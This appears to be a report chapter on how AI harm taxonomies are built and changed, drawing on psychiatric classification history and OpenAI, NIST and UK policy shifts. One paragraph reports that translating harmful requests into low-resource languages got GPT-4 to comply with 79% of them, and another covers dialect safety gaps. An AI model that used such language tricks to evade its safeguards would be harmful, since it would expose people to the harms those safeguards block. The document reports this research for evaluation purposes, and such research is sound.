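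Some of the disagreement comes from who the raters are. Deepak Kumar and colleagues (2021) asked more than 17,000 Americans to rate comments from social media. Young adults, LGBTQ people and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. Maarten Sap and colleagues (2022) found that conservative raters, and raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Aida Davani and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from more than 4,000 people in 21 countries and found that judgments of offensiveness varied by region and with raters' moral values.

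These differences between group averages predict an individual's labels poorly. When Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) gave a model the age, gender, education and sexual orientation of raters in Kumar's data, its predictions of how each person would label a comment did not significantly improve. A company therefore can't solve the problem just by hiring a demographically balanced team, though such a team may notice harms that a uniform one would miss.

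### Agreement does not make a category valid

A category is reliable if different people apply it the same way, and valid if it picks out what it is supposed to. The field trial researchers use fever to show the difference. Doctors can agree almost perfectly about who has a fever, but patients with fevers have many different diseases. The researchers add that reliability still matters, because a diagnosis that doctors can't apply consistently won't predict much about treatment.

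Merging categories can also raise agreement without making them more accurate. Several broad diagnoses did well in the trials, including autism spectrum disorder, which absorbed Asperger's disorder and scored 0.69. An AI company could end all disagreement over chess players by merging hate and harassment, but it would no longer know how many of its users were attacking religious or ethnic groups.

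Raters can also agree because they make the same mistake. If none of them knows African American English well, they may consistently label friendly messages as abusive. Their kappa would be high, and a filter trained on their labels would block people for sending friendly messages.

### Tighter definitions or recorded disagreement

When raters disagree, a company can rewrite its instructions until they agree, or it can treat the disagreement as information. Paul Röttger and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches on Twitter posts. Agreement on whether a post was hateful was about 0.2 among people asked for their personal opinion and nearly 0.8 among people who applied detailed guidelines. A short definition may not be enough to produce agreement. Ross and colleagues showed some participants Twitter's own rule, which moved their opinions towards it but did not make their labels more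 reliable.

The main argument for tighter definitions is fairness. Two users who post the same thing should get the same treatment, and people can't follow or contest a rule that depends on which moderator they get. Detailed instructions also reduce disagreements between moderators that come from carelessness rather than differing views.

The case for recording disagreement among raters is that detailed guidelines resolve it in favour of whoever wrote them. If most Black raters find a post threatening and most white raters do not, a majority vote in a mostly white group removes the only sign of a problem. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues (2022) built a system that predicts how individual raters would label a comment and lets a moderator choose a "jury" of raters. The moderators' juries changed the outcome for 14% of comments.

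Some of the differences in people's labels come from prejudice. Sap's study found that racist beliefs predicted how people labeled, and few companies would want those beliefs represented on the jury. Someone still has to decide whose disagreement counts, so this approach requires the same value judgment that critics object to in guidelines.

Tighter definitions are better for enforcement, where users need to know the rule. Disagreement among raters is more useful when a company is deciding what the rule should be, and later when it checks whether the rule treats some groups worse. A company can use both if it stores each rater's label along with the final decision. This costs very little, since it has already paid for the labels.

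## How categories are removed, merged or renamed

The people who maintain a harm taxonomy can delete a category, merge it with another, move it to a lower tier, narrow its definition or rename it. Each change affects testing and reporting differently.

| Change | Example | Effect on testing or reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | OpenAI took persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework | The framework no longer requires a test, though another rule may |
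| Merger | MLCommons moved false information about elections into "specialised advice" | Testing continues, but without a separate score |
| Demotion | OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a research tier | The company studies the risk, but no preset threshold can hold up a release |
| Narrowing | ICD-10 defined pedophilia as a sexual preference for children; ICD-11 also requires that the person has acted on it or is markedly distressed | Some cases drop out of the count |
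| Renaming | The WHO replaced the term "old age" in ICD-11 | Nothing changes if the definition stays the same |

A category's new name may not show whether its definition has changed. DSM-5 renamed pedophilia "pedophilic disorder" to separate the sexual interest from the disorder, but Münch and colleagues show that the manual kept the criteria in use since 2000.

The clearest example of demotion is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sorts categories into two tiers. For a "tracked" category, the company tests each major new model and must have safeguards in place before it releases one that crosses a set threshold. For a "research" category, it promises only to work on threat models and tests, and to share summaries where feasible. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to the research tier because it could not fully study nuclear weapons development, since much of the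 relevant knowledge is classified, and because a bomb also requires materials that are hard to get. It also split "model autonomy" into three categories. AI self-improvement stayed in the tracked tier, while long-range autonomy and self-replication moved to the research tier.

List owners give several reasons for removing, merging or renaming a category: new evidence shows that it was a mistake, another body or rule already covers the harm, or a government has new political priorities. These reasons can overlap, as they did when the American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its list of mental disorders in 1973.

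### Homosexuality and the DSM

The 1952 DSM classified homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the 1968 edition called it a "sexual deviation". *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015) explains that psychiatrists had drawn their conclusions from patients who came for treatment, and that some theories came from studies of prisoners.

Alfred Kinsey's surveys in the 1940s and 1950s found that homosexuality was much more common than psychiatrists believed, although later estimates are lower. In the late 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared the psychological test results of 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them psychiatric patients, and found no more signs of disturbance among the gay men. Her sample was too small to show how healthy gay men were on average, but it was enough to refute the common belief that all of them were severely disturbed.

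Most psychiatrists ignored this research until activists disrupted the American Psychiatric Association's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971. In San Francisco in 1970, protesters shouted down a panel on homosexuality and accused the audience of torture, according to *We Are Certain of Our Own Insanity* (Lewis, 2016). The association then gave activists a place on the programme, and in 1971 Frank Kameny and Barbara Gittings told psychiatrists about the stigma the diagnosis caused. They returned in 1972 with John Fryer, a gay psychiatrist who appeared in disguise as "Dr. H. Anonymous" because he feared for his career.

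Lewis argues that these campaigners presented the diagnosis as a mistake that better science would correct. Many other gay activists rejected psychiatry's authority altogether and cared little how it classified them.

#### The board's decision

Robert Spitzer, who later edited DSM-III, wrote the case for removing homosexuality as a diagnosis. In a paper printed in the American Psychiatric Association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973), he argued that a psychiatric disorder must regularly cause distress or come with a general impairment in functioning. Many gay people had neither. He wrote that if failing to function heterosexually were enough for a diagnosis, the manual would also have to list celibacy, vegetarianism and male chauvinism.

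Supporters of the diagnosis argued that removing it would give official approval to a disturbance in sexual development and discourage people from seeking treatment they needed. They also thought the association would be giving in to a small group of activists.

Accounts differ on how Spitzer's proposal reached the board. Drescher writes that the committee responsible for the manual's categories agreed with Spitzer. In *The removal of pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality*, Zachar and Kendler (2012) write that he expected to lose in that committee, so he bypassed it and won the support of three others. On 15 December 1973 the board voted to remove the diagnosis of homosexuality. Time magazine reported 13 votes in favour, two abstentions and four absences.

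#### The members' vote

Psychoanalysts led by Charles Socarides and Irving Bieber collected more than 200 signatures and forced a postal vote of the whole membership on the board's decision. The association announced the result in April 1974 (Schmeck, *Psychiatrists Approve Change on Homosexuals*, 1974).

| | Votes | Share of ballots |
|---|---|---|
| For the board's decision | 5,854 | 58% |
| Against | 3,810 | 38% |
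| Abstained | 367 | 4% |

*8 Psychiatrists Are Seeking New Vote on Homosexuality as Mental Illness* (Kihss, 1974) puts the number of eligible voters at 17,910, which makes the turnout about 56%. The official count contradicts opponents' later claim that only 25% had voted. Their complaint about the campaign was stronger. The association's leaders had signed a letter urging members to support the board, and the National Gay Task Force, a gay rights group, had conceived and paid for the letter. Eight psychiatrists demanded a new vote on these grounds, but the result stood.

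Many members may still have thought that homosexuality was an illness. Time's *Sexes* describes a survey four years later in which a journal sent questionnaires to 10,000 members, and 69% of the first 2,500 respondents called homosexuality "usually a pathological adaptation". People with strong views may have replied sooner, so the true figure could be lower. The survey also doesn't contradict the vote, because Spitzer had assured members in his paper that they could accept the change without agreeing that homosexuality was normal.

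#### The diagnoses that replaced it

In 1973 the board replaced the diagnosis of homosexuality with "sexual orientation disturbance", which applied to people who were troubled by their attraction to their own sex or wanted to change it. The new category kept the old code, 302.0, with the word "homosexuality" in brackets after the name. Doctors could therefore keep trying to make patients heterosexual, and Drescher presumes that insurers could keep paying for it.

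The American Psychiatric Association's *DSM-III Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (1980) replaced this diagnosis with "ego-dystonic homosexuality", which it reserved for people who wanted to become heterosexual and found their homosexual arousal a persistent source of distress. Critics asked whether people unhappy about being short also had a mental disorder. The association dropped the diagnosis in 1987.

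Other lists were slower to change. In a resolution, the American Psychological Association (1987) noted that many psychologists filed insurance claims and did research using the American version of the ICD, which still had the diagnosis. The WHO removed homosexuality from the ICD in 1990 but added a diagnosis for people distressed by their orientation, as *Proposed declassification of disease categories related to sexual orientation* describes. That diagnosis lasted until ICD-11.

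#### Votes and science

Psychiatry's opponents used the members' vote on the diagnosis of homosexuality as an argument against the profession for decades, according to Psychiatric News' *Courageous Actions Led to Removal of Homosexuality as a Diagnosis in DSM*. They argued that diagnosis is not science if a majority can decide what counts as an illness. But the defenders of the diagnosis had asked for the vote, because they expected to win it.

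Zachar and Kendler compare the case with astronomers' 2006 decision that Pluto is not a planet. Only a few hundred of the International Astronomical Union's 9,000 members were still at the conference for the vote. In both cases, the losing side complained about politics and procedure, but its main objection was that the wrong group of experts had won. Zachar and Kendler think that scientists should leave such disputes open when they can, and that otherwise well-informed experts should decide by a procedure their colleagues consider fair. Psychiatrists can rarely wait, because insurers need diagnostic codes and patients need treatment.

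This defence of voting seems right, because the dispute was about a definition as well as the facts. Hooker could show that gay men did as well as other men on psychological tests, but not that a disorder must involve distress or impairment. Spitzer later argued, in *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III* (1981), that the issue was a value judgment about heterosexuality. The protests forced psychiatrists to look at evidence they had ignored for years, and that evidence undermined the old diagnosis. The members' vote added no evidence, but it showed that the decision had enough support to last.

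### Asperger's disorder

In 2013, DSM-5 merged Asperger's disorder, autistic disorder and two other diagnoses into autism spectrum disorder. People with Asperger's had many of the social difficulties of autism but no significant delays in early language or thinking.

DSM-5 merged the autism-related diagnoses into one mainly because of evidence about how clinics assigned them. Catherine Lord and colleagues (2012) studied 2,102 young people at 12 university clinics that all used the same standard tests. The clinic a child attended was the best predictor of which diagnosis the child received, ahead of the child's symptoms. Under the single diagnosis, clinicians record language ability, intellectual ability and how much support the person needs.

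Many people diagnosed with Asperger's disorder objected. Some called themselves "Aspies" and had found friends and an explanation for their lives through the label. Others feared that they would lose services, or that employers and neighbours would treat them worse if they were called autistic. The fear of losing services became more credible when James McPartland and colleagues (2012) applied draft criteria to old field trial data and found that only 25% of people with Asperger's disorder would qualify for the new diagnosis. Marisela Huerta and colleagues (2012) used more detailed records of 4,453 children with autism-related diagnoses and found that 91% would qualify. The field trial data came from a study of different criteria and lacked some of the relevant information, so the higher figure is probably more reliable for children.

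The association also added a note to the manual that people with a well-established diagnosis of Asperger's should receive the new diagnosis. This protected existing patients, but not people with similar symptoms who had not yet seen a doctor.

Autistic people disagreed about the change. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network, an American group run by autistic people, supported a single diagnosis, partly because some states funded services for autism but not for Asperger's. It also hoped the merger would weaken the idea that people with Asperger's were superior to other autistic people.

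An AI company that merges two harm categories is unlikely to face this kind of opposition, because few people build an identity around a moderation category and most users would never know it had changed.

### "Old age" in ICD-11

The WHO withdrew the term "old age" from ICD-11 after a dispute over wording. ICD-10 had a code for "senility", which doctors could use when an elderly person declined or died without a more specific diagnosis, and ICD-11 renamed it "old age". Campaigners, many of them in Latin America, feared missed diagnoses and worried that insurers or employers would treat every older person as sick.

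The term was reasonable to defend because it was in the chapter on symptoms and signs, not among the diseases, and doctors sometimes have no better explanation for a death at 97. Some researchers also wanted the classification to recognise ageing more clearly because they thought this would help them develop drugs against ageing.

The WHO kept the code but changed its name to "ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity". "Intrinsic capacity" is the WHO's term for all of a person's physical and mental abilities. The new name makes clear that the code describes a decline rather than an age, though few families would understand it on a death certificate. Doctors still use the plainer term "old age", which Queen Elizabeth II's death certificate gave as the cause of her death in September 2022.

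### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, when recent models had already reached "medium" in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The original framework tracked persuasion as one of four risks, each rated from "low" to "critical". It barred the release of any model that still scored "high" after safeguards, so a higher persuasion score could have blocked a release.

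OpenAI said persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria. The framework covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also thought many of the problems needed a society-wide response, such as laws on labelling AI content. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

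A critic told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. But an anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He said the risk was hard to test before release and vaguer than the risk of someone using AI to build a chemical weapon.

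These arguments are better reasons for demoting persuasion than for deleting it. OpenAI had just created a research tier for risks that it could not yet measure well or that did not meet its criteria, and it put nuclear threats there. It did not explain why it didn't put persuasion there too. The company already had some tests of persuasion, including one that compared its models' arguments with human replies on a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. Such a test may reveal little about the effect on an election, which is a reason for more research.

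The old category required OpenAI to find out what its models could do before releasing them. Restrictions on political campaigning also do not replace that requirement, because they only limit what users may do.

Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite on 22 September 2025, adding harmful manipulation to its safety framework. The new category covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company based the category on its research into how generative AI manipulates people and promised to keep working on ways to measure the risk. Google then tested Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, and reported that the model had not reached the framework's warning level for manipulation.

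#### Where the frameworks stand in late 2026

OpenAI has not restored manipulation to the Preparedness Framework, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists harmful manipulation beside cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. That document explains how the company complies with Californian and EU rules. It sets a much lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework does, and includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

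The manipulation entry requires less than the other three. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other risks and sets tiers for them, but it calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no tiers for it. The company still prefers to monitor how people use its models after release.

OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework to a new model, and the company does not appear to have published a replacement since.

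As signatories of the EU's code, Google and OpenAI have to assess manipulation whether or not their own frameworks include it. For OpenAI, the code restored part of a duty the company had dropped. The code was still a draft when OpenAI dropped persuasion, so the company could not have relied on it as a finished replacement.

Psychiatry is a poor guide to this case because gay people asked psychiatrists to stop classifying them as ill, whereas OpenAI removed a category that applied to its own product.

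### The NIST framework

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to revise its AI Risk Management Framework by removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST published the framework in 2023 as a voluntary guide, which companies use to find and manage risks from AI.

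The administration argued that AI policy should protect free speech and that AI systems should be accurate rather than serve a social agenda. An executive order issued the same day gave the example of an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including America's founders, because its developers had put diversity ahead of accuracy. The plan also presented climate policy as an obstacle to building data centres and power plants.

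The free speech argument is strongest for misinformation, since an agency that lists it as a risk may influence what companies treat as false. It is weaker for discrimination and environmental damage, which people can often measure without judging anyone's opinions. The plan offered no new evidence that any of these risks had shrunk and did not assign them to another agency, so this was a change of political priorities.

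NIST had already started to change its language. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that new instructions for researchers working with its AI Safety Institute no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", and included a request to work on reducing "ideological bias". In June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the 2023 text of the risk framework was still the current version at the end of 2025.

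Deleting a category from a voluntary guide can have legal effects. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives companies a defence if they substantially comply with NIST's companion guide on generative AI. That guide lists 12 risks, including harmful bias, environmental impacts and "information integrity", which covers misinformation. If NIST removed these three, a company might be able to ignore them and still use the defence.

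### The UK's AI Security Institute

Britain had narrowed the work of its own institute a few months earlier. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute's main role is still to test new models before and after release, according to *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Rough, 2026).

The announcement also changed which risks the institute would study. When the institute launched in 2023, the government promised that it would examine risks from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. Now the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would set up a team with the Home Office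 to study criminal misuse.

Kyle called this the logical next step and said the institute's main job was to protect citizens from people who would use AI against the country's institutions and way of life. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that the government had explicitly excluded bias.

A small institute may do better work with fewer subjects, and Hogarth's description suggests that the change was smaller in practice than on paper. Politics probably influenced the decision too, because the announcement came days after Britain and the United States had refused to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. Britain's equality and data protection regulators already dealt with discrimination, but they did not test the most advanced models before release, so no other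 public body took over that part of the institute's original task.

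## Which harms the lists leave out

Most of the harms missing from AI harm lists were never added, because of how people collect, define and test for harms. Some harms build up over many small events, or happen without any one person or system being responsible. Others affect people whom those who wrote the list never consulted. Single-prompt tests can't detect some harms, and others go unnoticed in a category called "other".

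### What 74 frameworks cover

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks taken from other people's lists, which makes it a good place to look for gaps. According to the 2026 edition of *The AI risk repository*, the researchers retrieved 17,288 records and screened 7,945 of them, using software that puts likely matches first. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43 that set out a general classification of AI risks. They later added 31 more, mostly on experts' advice.

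The researchers recorded each risk as its authors had presented it, and one researcher assigned it to a category. They have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way.

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the database grew from about 770 entries in its first version, in August 2024, to more than 1,700 in its fourth, in December 2025. Many entries describe the same harm in different words, so there are fewer distinct harms than entries. In December 2024 the MIT AI Risk Repository (2024) sorted its entries into 23 subdomains. It has since added one, for multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact and fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude. The newer frameworks therefore seem mostly to repeat harms that older ones had named, though the researchers may also have fitted some new risks into old categories.

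Unfair discrimination is the most common subdomain, appearing in 63% of the frameworks, followed by cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm at 60%. The least common are AI welfare and rights, in two documents (3%), and multi-agent risks, in five (7%). The median framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and none covers more than 20.

A framework can also cover a broad category of harm but omit specific harms within it. Only 16% of the frameworks mention the subdomain of unequal performance across groups, which includes problems such as a speech recogniser that works badly for people with a certain accent. Most frameworks that discuss discrimination omit this form of it.

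These figures show how much attention each risk gets but not how important it is, because the researchers did not record how likely or severe each risk is. A framework may also leave out AI welfare because its authors doubt that AI systems can suffer.

### What governments cover

The MIT researchers and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also used the MIT subdomains to sort laws and policies. CSET keeps an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards called AGORA. In a pilot, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, according to CSET, used it to classify more than 950 documents. In April, CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an extension to more than 1,000 documents.

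For each subdomain, the model gave a document a score of 1 for no mention, 2 for a brief mention and 3 for detailed measures. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that more documents covered the security of AI systems than any other subdomain, followed by governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, privacy, and lack of transparency. The fewest covered AI welfare. Multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort, concentration of power and environmental harm also ranked near the bottom.

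Most of the documents come from the United States, and most of those are federal, so the results are weak evidence about the rest of the world. The model also tended to overrate documents that used the language of governance, which may have inflated the figure for governance failure in particular.

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. The table compares their counts with the repository's figures.

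| Subdomain | Share of frameworks in the repository | Share of US federal documents | Federal documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 13% | 37 |
| Privacy | 56% | 27% | 48 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 38% | 71 |
| Inequality and job quality | 44% | 5% | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 41% | 3% | 1 |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 6% | 2 |
| Security of AI systems | 34% | 49% | 73 |
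| Devaluation of human effort | 32% | 2% | 0 |
| Governance failure | 27% | 39% | 107 |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 1% | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | 0% | 0 |

The federal percentages are bound to be lower, because a bill usually deals with one or two problems while a framework tries to list many. The order of the harms, from most to least mentioned, is more informative. More frameworks mention inequality and job quality than the security of AI systems, but among federal documents, nearly ten times as many mention security as mention inequality and job quality. Federal officials and legislators mostly left out these economic harms, which researchers had already named.

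Hung and colleagues found that the gaps tend to occur where a harm is complex, indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible for it. They also note that people disagree about how to distribute the gains and losses from AI, which makes it harder to write rules on the subject.

Older laws may fill some of the gaps, though no older body of law covers AI welfare. AGORA leaves out most laws that apply to everybody, so a pollution rule that covers data centres would not count unless it dealt with AI. This also affects the results for finance, because banks already have to follow many general rules on fraud. Experts in a separate survey rated the finance sector extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 20% of the federal documents on fraud and scams mention it.

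### Harms without a single event

In February 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting stories after it received about 500 machine-written ones in less than a month. One bad story takes up a few minutes of an editor's time, but hundreds of them can close a magazine to new writers. A filter that checked each request separately would have missed this harm, because each request was only for a short story.

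Incident databases have trouble with such harms because they collect events. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) notes that both the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC define an incident as a single event, and that AIAAIC also requires it to be "sudden". A newspaper is more likely to report that a company has replaced 200 translators with AI than that thousands of freelance translators each got slightly less work this year.

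Environmental damage is even harder to find in these records. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate the harm in reports from the AI Incident Database, and it rates only one incident above "negligible" for direct environmental damage. The large amounts of electricity that data centres use every day don't count as an incident.

In other cases there are clear events but no single responsible act. Suppose a woman applies for 30 jobs and the same screening software rejects her each time. Each employer has turned down one applicant, which it is usually free to do, but together they have shut her out of her profession. Connor Toups and colleagues (2023) compared competing commercial AI systems for text, images and speech on 11 datasets, and found that some people got a wrong result from every system available. Improvements to individual systems rarely helped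 these people. Testing each product separately could measure its error rate but would not reveal this pattern.

### Tangible and intangible harm

CSET's AI Harm Framework, which the MIT tracker builds on, defines an AI harm as a harm directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. This definition fits each of the woman's rejections better than it fits their combined effect.

CSET divides harms into two kinds. Tangible harm is observable, verifiable and definitive, such as an injury or a financial loss. Intangible harm can't be directly observed or has no material effect, as with many violations of privacy. CSET says tangible harm is easier to detect and gives more consistent data. That is a good practical reason to count it separately, but it also means the best data will usually cover the harms that are easiest to see.

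The framework lets users add categories, and MIT has done so. The tracker's harm scale had 10 categories in June 2026 and now has 13. The three additions are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

Adding more categories to a list doesn't solve the problem of slow harms. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* scores one incident at a time, so by its own account it "does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events", such as labour displacement.

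The extra categories may also be hard to apply. In a pilot for MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts rated the severity of ten incidents on the original ten categories. Their agreement was only 0.31 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The pilot was small and some of the reports were incomplete. But psychological and epistemic harm are probably harder to judge from a news report than property damage, so agreement on the new categories could be even lower. MIT says its language model now agrees with the experts' consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, which is not a high standard if the experts agree this little.

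### Harms that one prompt can't show

Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models statements in African American English and in standard American English, and asked them to decide hypothetical criminal trials. The models convicted 69% of the speakers of African American English and 62% of the others. In a second experiment, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment for 28% of the speakers of African American English and 23% of the others. When the researchers asked the models directly about Black people, the answers were much more positive.

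AILuminate has no category for bias, partly because a grader who read any one of these verdicts would see nothing wrong with it. A major safety test can therefore leave out discrimination even when it is the most common entry in the frameworks.

Emotional reliance on a chatbot is also hard to test for, in this case because it may take weeks to develop. Multi-agent risks arise only when at least two AI systems interact. The AI risk repository describes an experiment with driving models that had learned either American or Indian customs for letting emergency vehicles pass. When researchers put the models on the same road, they blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, although each was following a custom meant to clear a path. A model that behaves well among cars with the same customs can still cause this problem.

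List makers have started to cover AI agents, but mostly in separate lists. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) compares its categories with those of 18 other frameworks and finds strong coverage of agents only in frameworks written for them. The gap in the general lists may be temporary, since many of them were written when chatbots could only answer questions.

### People absent from the drafting

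Some lists include harms that others leave out, such as those based on caste. OpenAI includes caste in its definition of hate, so its filter should catch a message that calls for violence against Dalits, the people at the bottom of the Hindu caste system. But BBQ, a widely used test for social bias in language models, does not cover caste. It covers nine characteristics that its developers chose for the United States.

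Khyati Khandelwal and colleagues (2023) built a test for India. They gave models pairs of sentences, one with a stereotype about caste or religion and one that reversed it, and checked which one the model preferred. On caste, GPT-3.5 and two older OpenAI models preferred the stereotype 63% to 79% of the time. Most of the models tested were more biased on caste and religion than on gender and race, which Western researchers had studied for longer. MIT Technology Review used part of the same dataset in 2025 and found that GPT-5 chose the stereotype in about three-quarters of the sentences.

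These tests for caste bias force the model to choose between two groups, so they can't show how often it would express a stereotype in ordinary conversation. But the results are strong enough to justify a standard test. Developers might have thought of one sooner if they had worked with more Indian colleagues.

The MIT repository may miss such harms for a similar reason. Its researchers excluded documents that were not in English, because they lacked the resources to find and translate them. They also excluded frameworks about a single location, because they wanted general lists. The repository does include work from outside the West, such as a framework from the Shanghai AI Lab, but these rules would exclude a list of AI harms in India even if it were in English.

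Even a harm that is on every list can go undetected in another language. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages, they got GPT-4 to comply with 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English. Developers have had three years to fix this weakness, but a company that tests mainly in English will be late to discover new weaknesses in other languages.

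Dialects cause similar problems within a language. *SalamahBench* contains 8,270 harmful prompts in the 12 MLCommons categories, each in Modern Standard Arabic and in Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic. Earlier Arabic safety tests mostly used standard Arabic, which people use for formal writing, or did not record the dialect. The researchers found that a model's results in standard Arabic did not predict whether it would become more or less safe in a dialect, or by how much. Models became less safe in some categories even when their overall scores did not show it.

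The models ranked much the same across dialects, so a test in standard Arabic may be good enough for choosing between two models. But it is a poor guide to how safely either will answer someone who uses Moroccan Arabic.

### "Other" and "not otherwise specified"

Editors of psychiatric manuals have long had to deal with patients who are clearly ill but don't meet the criteria for a named disorder. DSM-IV had "not otherwise specified" diagnoses for these patients. Eating disorders are the best-known example. A bulimia diagnosis required bingeing and purging at least twice a week for three months. A woman who did this once a week had an "eating disorder not otherwise specified", and so did one who met every criterion for anorexia except that she still had periods.

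Christopher Fairburn and Kristin Bohn (2005) reviewed studies of adult outpatients and found that about 60% of those with an eating disorder had the residual diagnosis, "eating disorder not otherwise specified". Scott Crow and colleagues (2009) checked death records for 1,885 former outpatients and found that 5.2% of those with the residual diagnosis had died, compared with 4.0% of those with anorexia and 3.9% of those with bulimia, even though the label sounds like one for mild cases.

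DSM-5 lowered the frequency threshold for bulimia to once a week, dropped missed periods from the criteria for anorexia, and made binge eating disorder a separate diagnosis. When Rollyn Ornstein and colleagues (2013) applied the proposed criteria to 215 young patients, the share with the residual diagnosis fell from 62% to 33%. Looser criteria were bound to have this effect, so the fall doesn't prove that the new boundaries are right. But the editors had seen from the heavy use of the residual diagnosis that the old boundaries did not fit most patients.

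DSM-5 also split "not otherwise specified" in two. A clinician can choose "other specified" and record why the patient doesn't fit, or "unspecified" without giving a reason.

AI researchers could use the same distinction. The MIT repository sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, and 21% fall under "Other". Some of these risks arise from the interaction between people and AI, as when a lonely user and a flattering chatbot reinforce each other's worst tendencies. Others are in the category because the original authors did not make the cause clear. The first group may deserve its own category, while the second only needs better descriptions, but the 21% figure doesn't separate them.

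OpenAI's moderation service has no "other" category. If a harmful message fits none of its 13 categories, the service may give it low scores on all of them, and nobody can count such messages to see whether the list needs another entry.

A taxonomy can also hide harms by forcing a choice between categories. Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026), in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, note that MIT's incident data put each incident in a single risk domain, although many incidents involve several. If a scammer clones a politician's voice to ask for donations, the data can list the incident under malicious use or misinformation, but not both.

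### What incident studies find

Studies of real incidents can show which harms the list makers did not expect. Li and colleagues combined the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC and kept the 499 incidents that involved generative AI. Two researchers practised together on a tenth of the cases, classified the rest separately, and then discussed every disagreement. They started from two existing taxonomies and ended with 41 harms in 12 categories.

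Only one of the 41 harms, which they called "overburdening ecosystems", was missing from the earlier work they had reviewed. The term would fit what happened to *Clarkesworld*. Researchers had already named nearly all the harms in the incident reports. This is reassuring about the academic lists, but incident reports could not have revealed many of the slow harms that those lists might also lack.

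More surprisingly, most incidents harmed somebody other than the user, and malicious use was a common cause. An earlier study of 639 incidents, which covered AI more broadly, had found that most victims were using the system themselves. A woman shown in a fake nude image may never have used the app that produced it. The company would then have no conversation of hers to review, so a list based on users' complaints or chat logs may leave out what happened to her.

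Li and colleagues recorded at most two harms per incident, choosing the most severe, so their totals leave out lesser harms. When a report was unclear about whether anyone had been hurt, they assumed the worst case. Their figures are better evidence of the range of harms than of how common each one is. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, a 2024 paper, concludes that incident editors cannot avoid uncertainty about causes and the extent of harm.

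For their *AI Model Risk Catalog*, Pooja Rao and colleagues (2025) went through nearly 460,000 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models on the website Hugging Face, and found only about 3,000 distinct mentions of risk. They compared these with the MIT repository and the AI Incident Database. Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias and safety, while researchers paid more attention to effects on society. Both groups paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which were common in the incidents.

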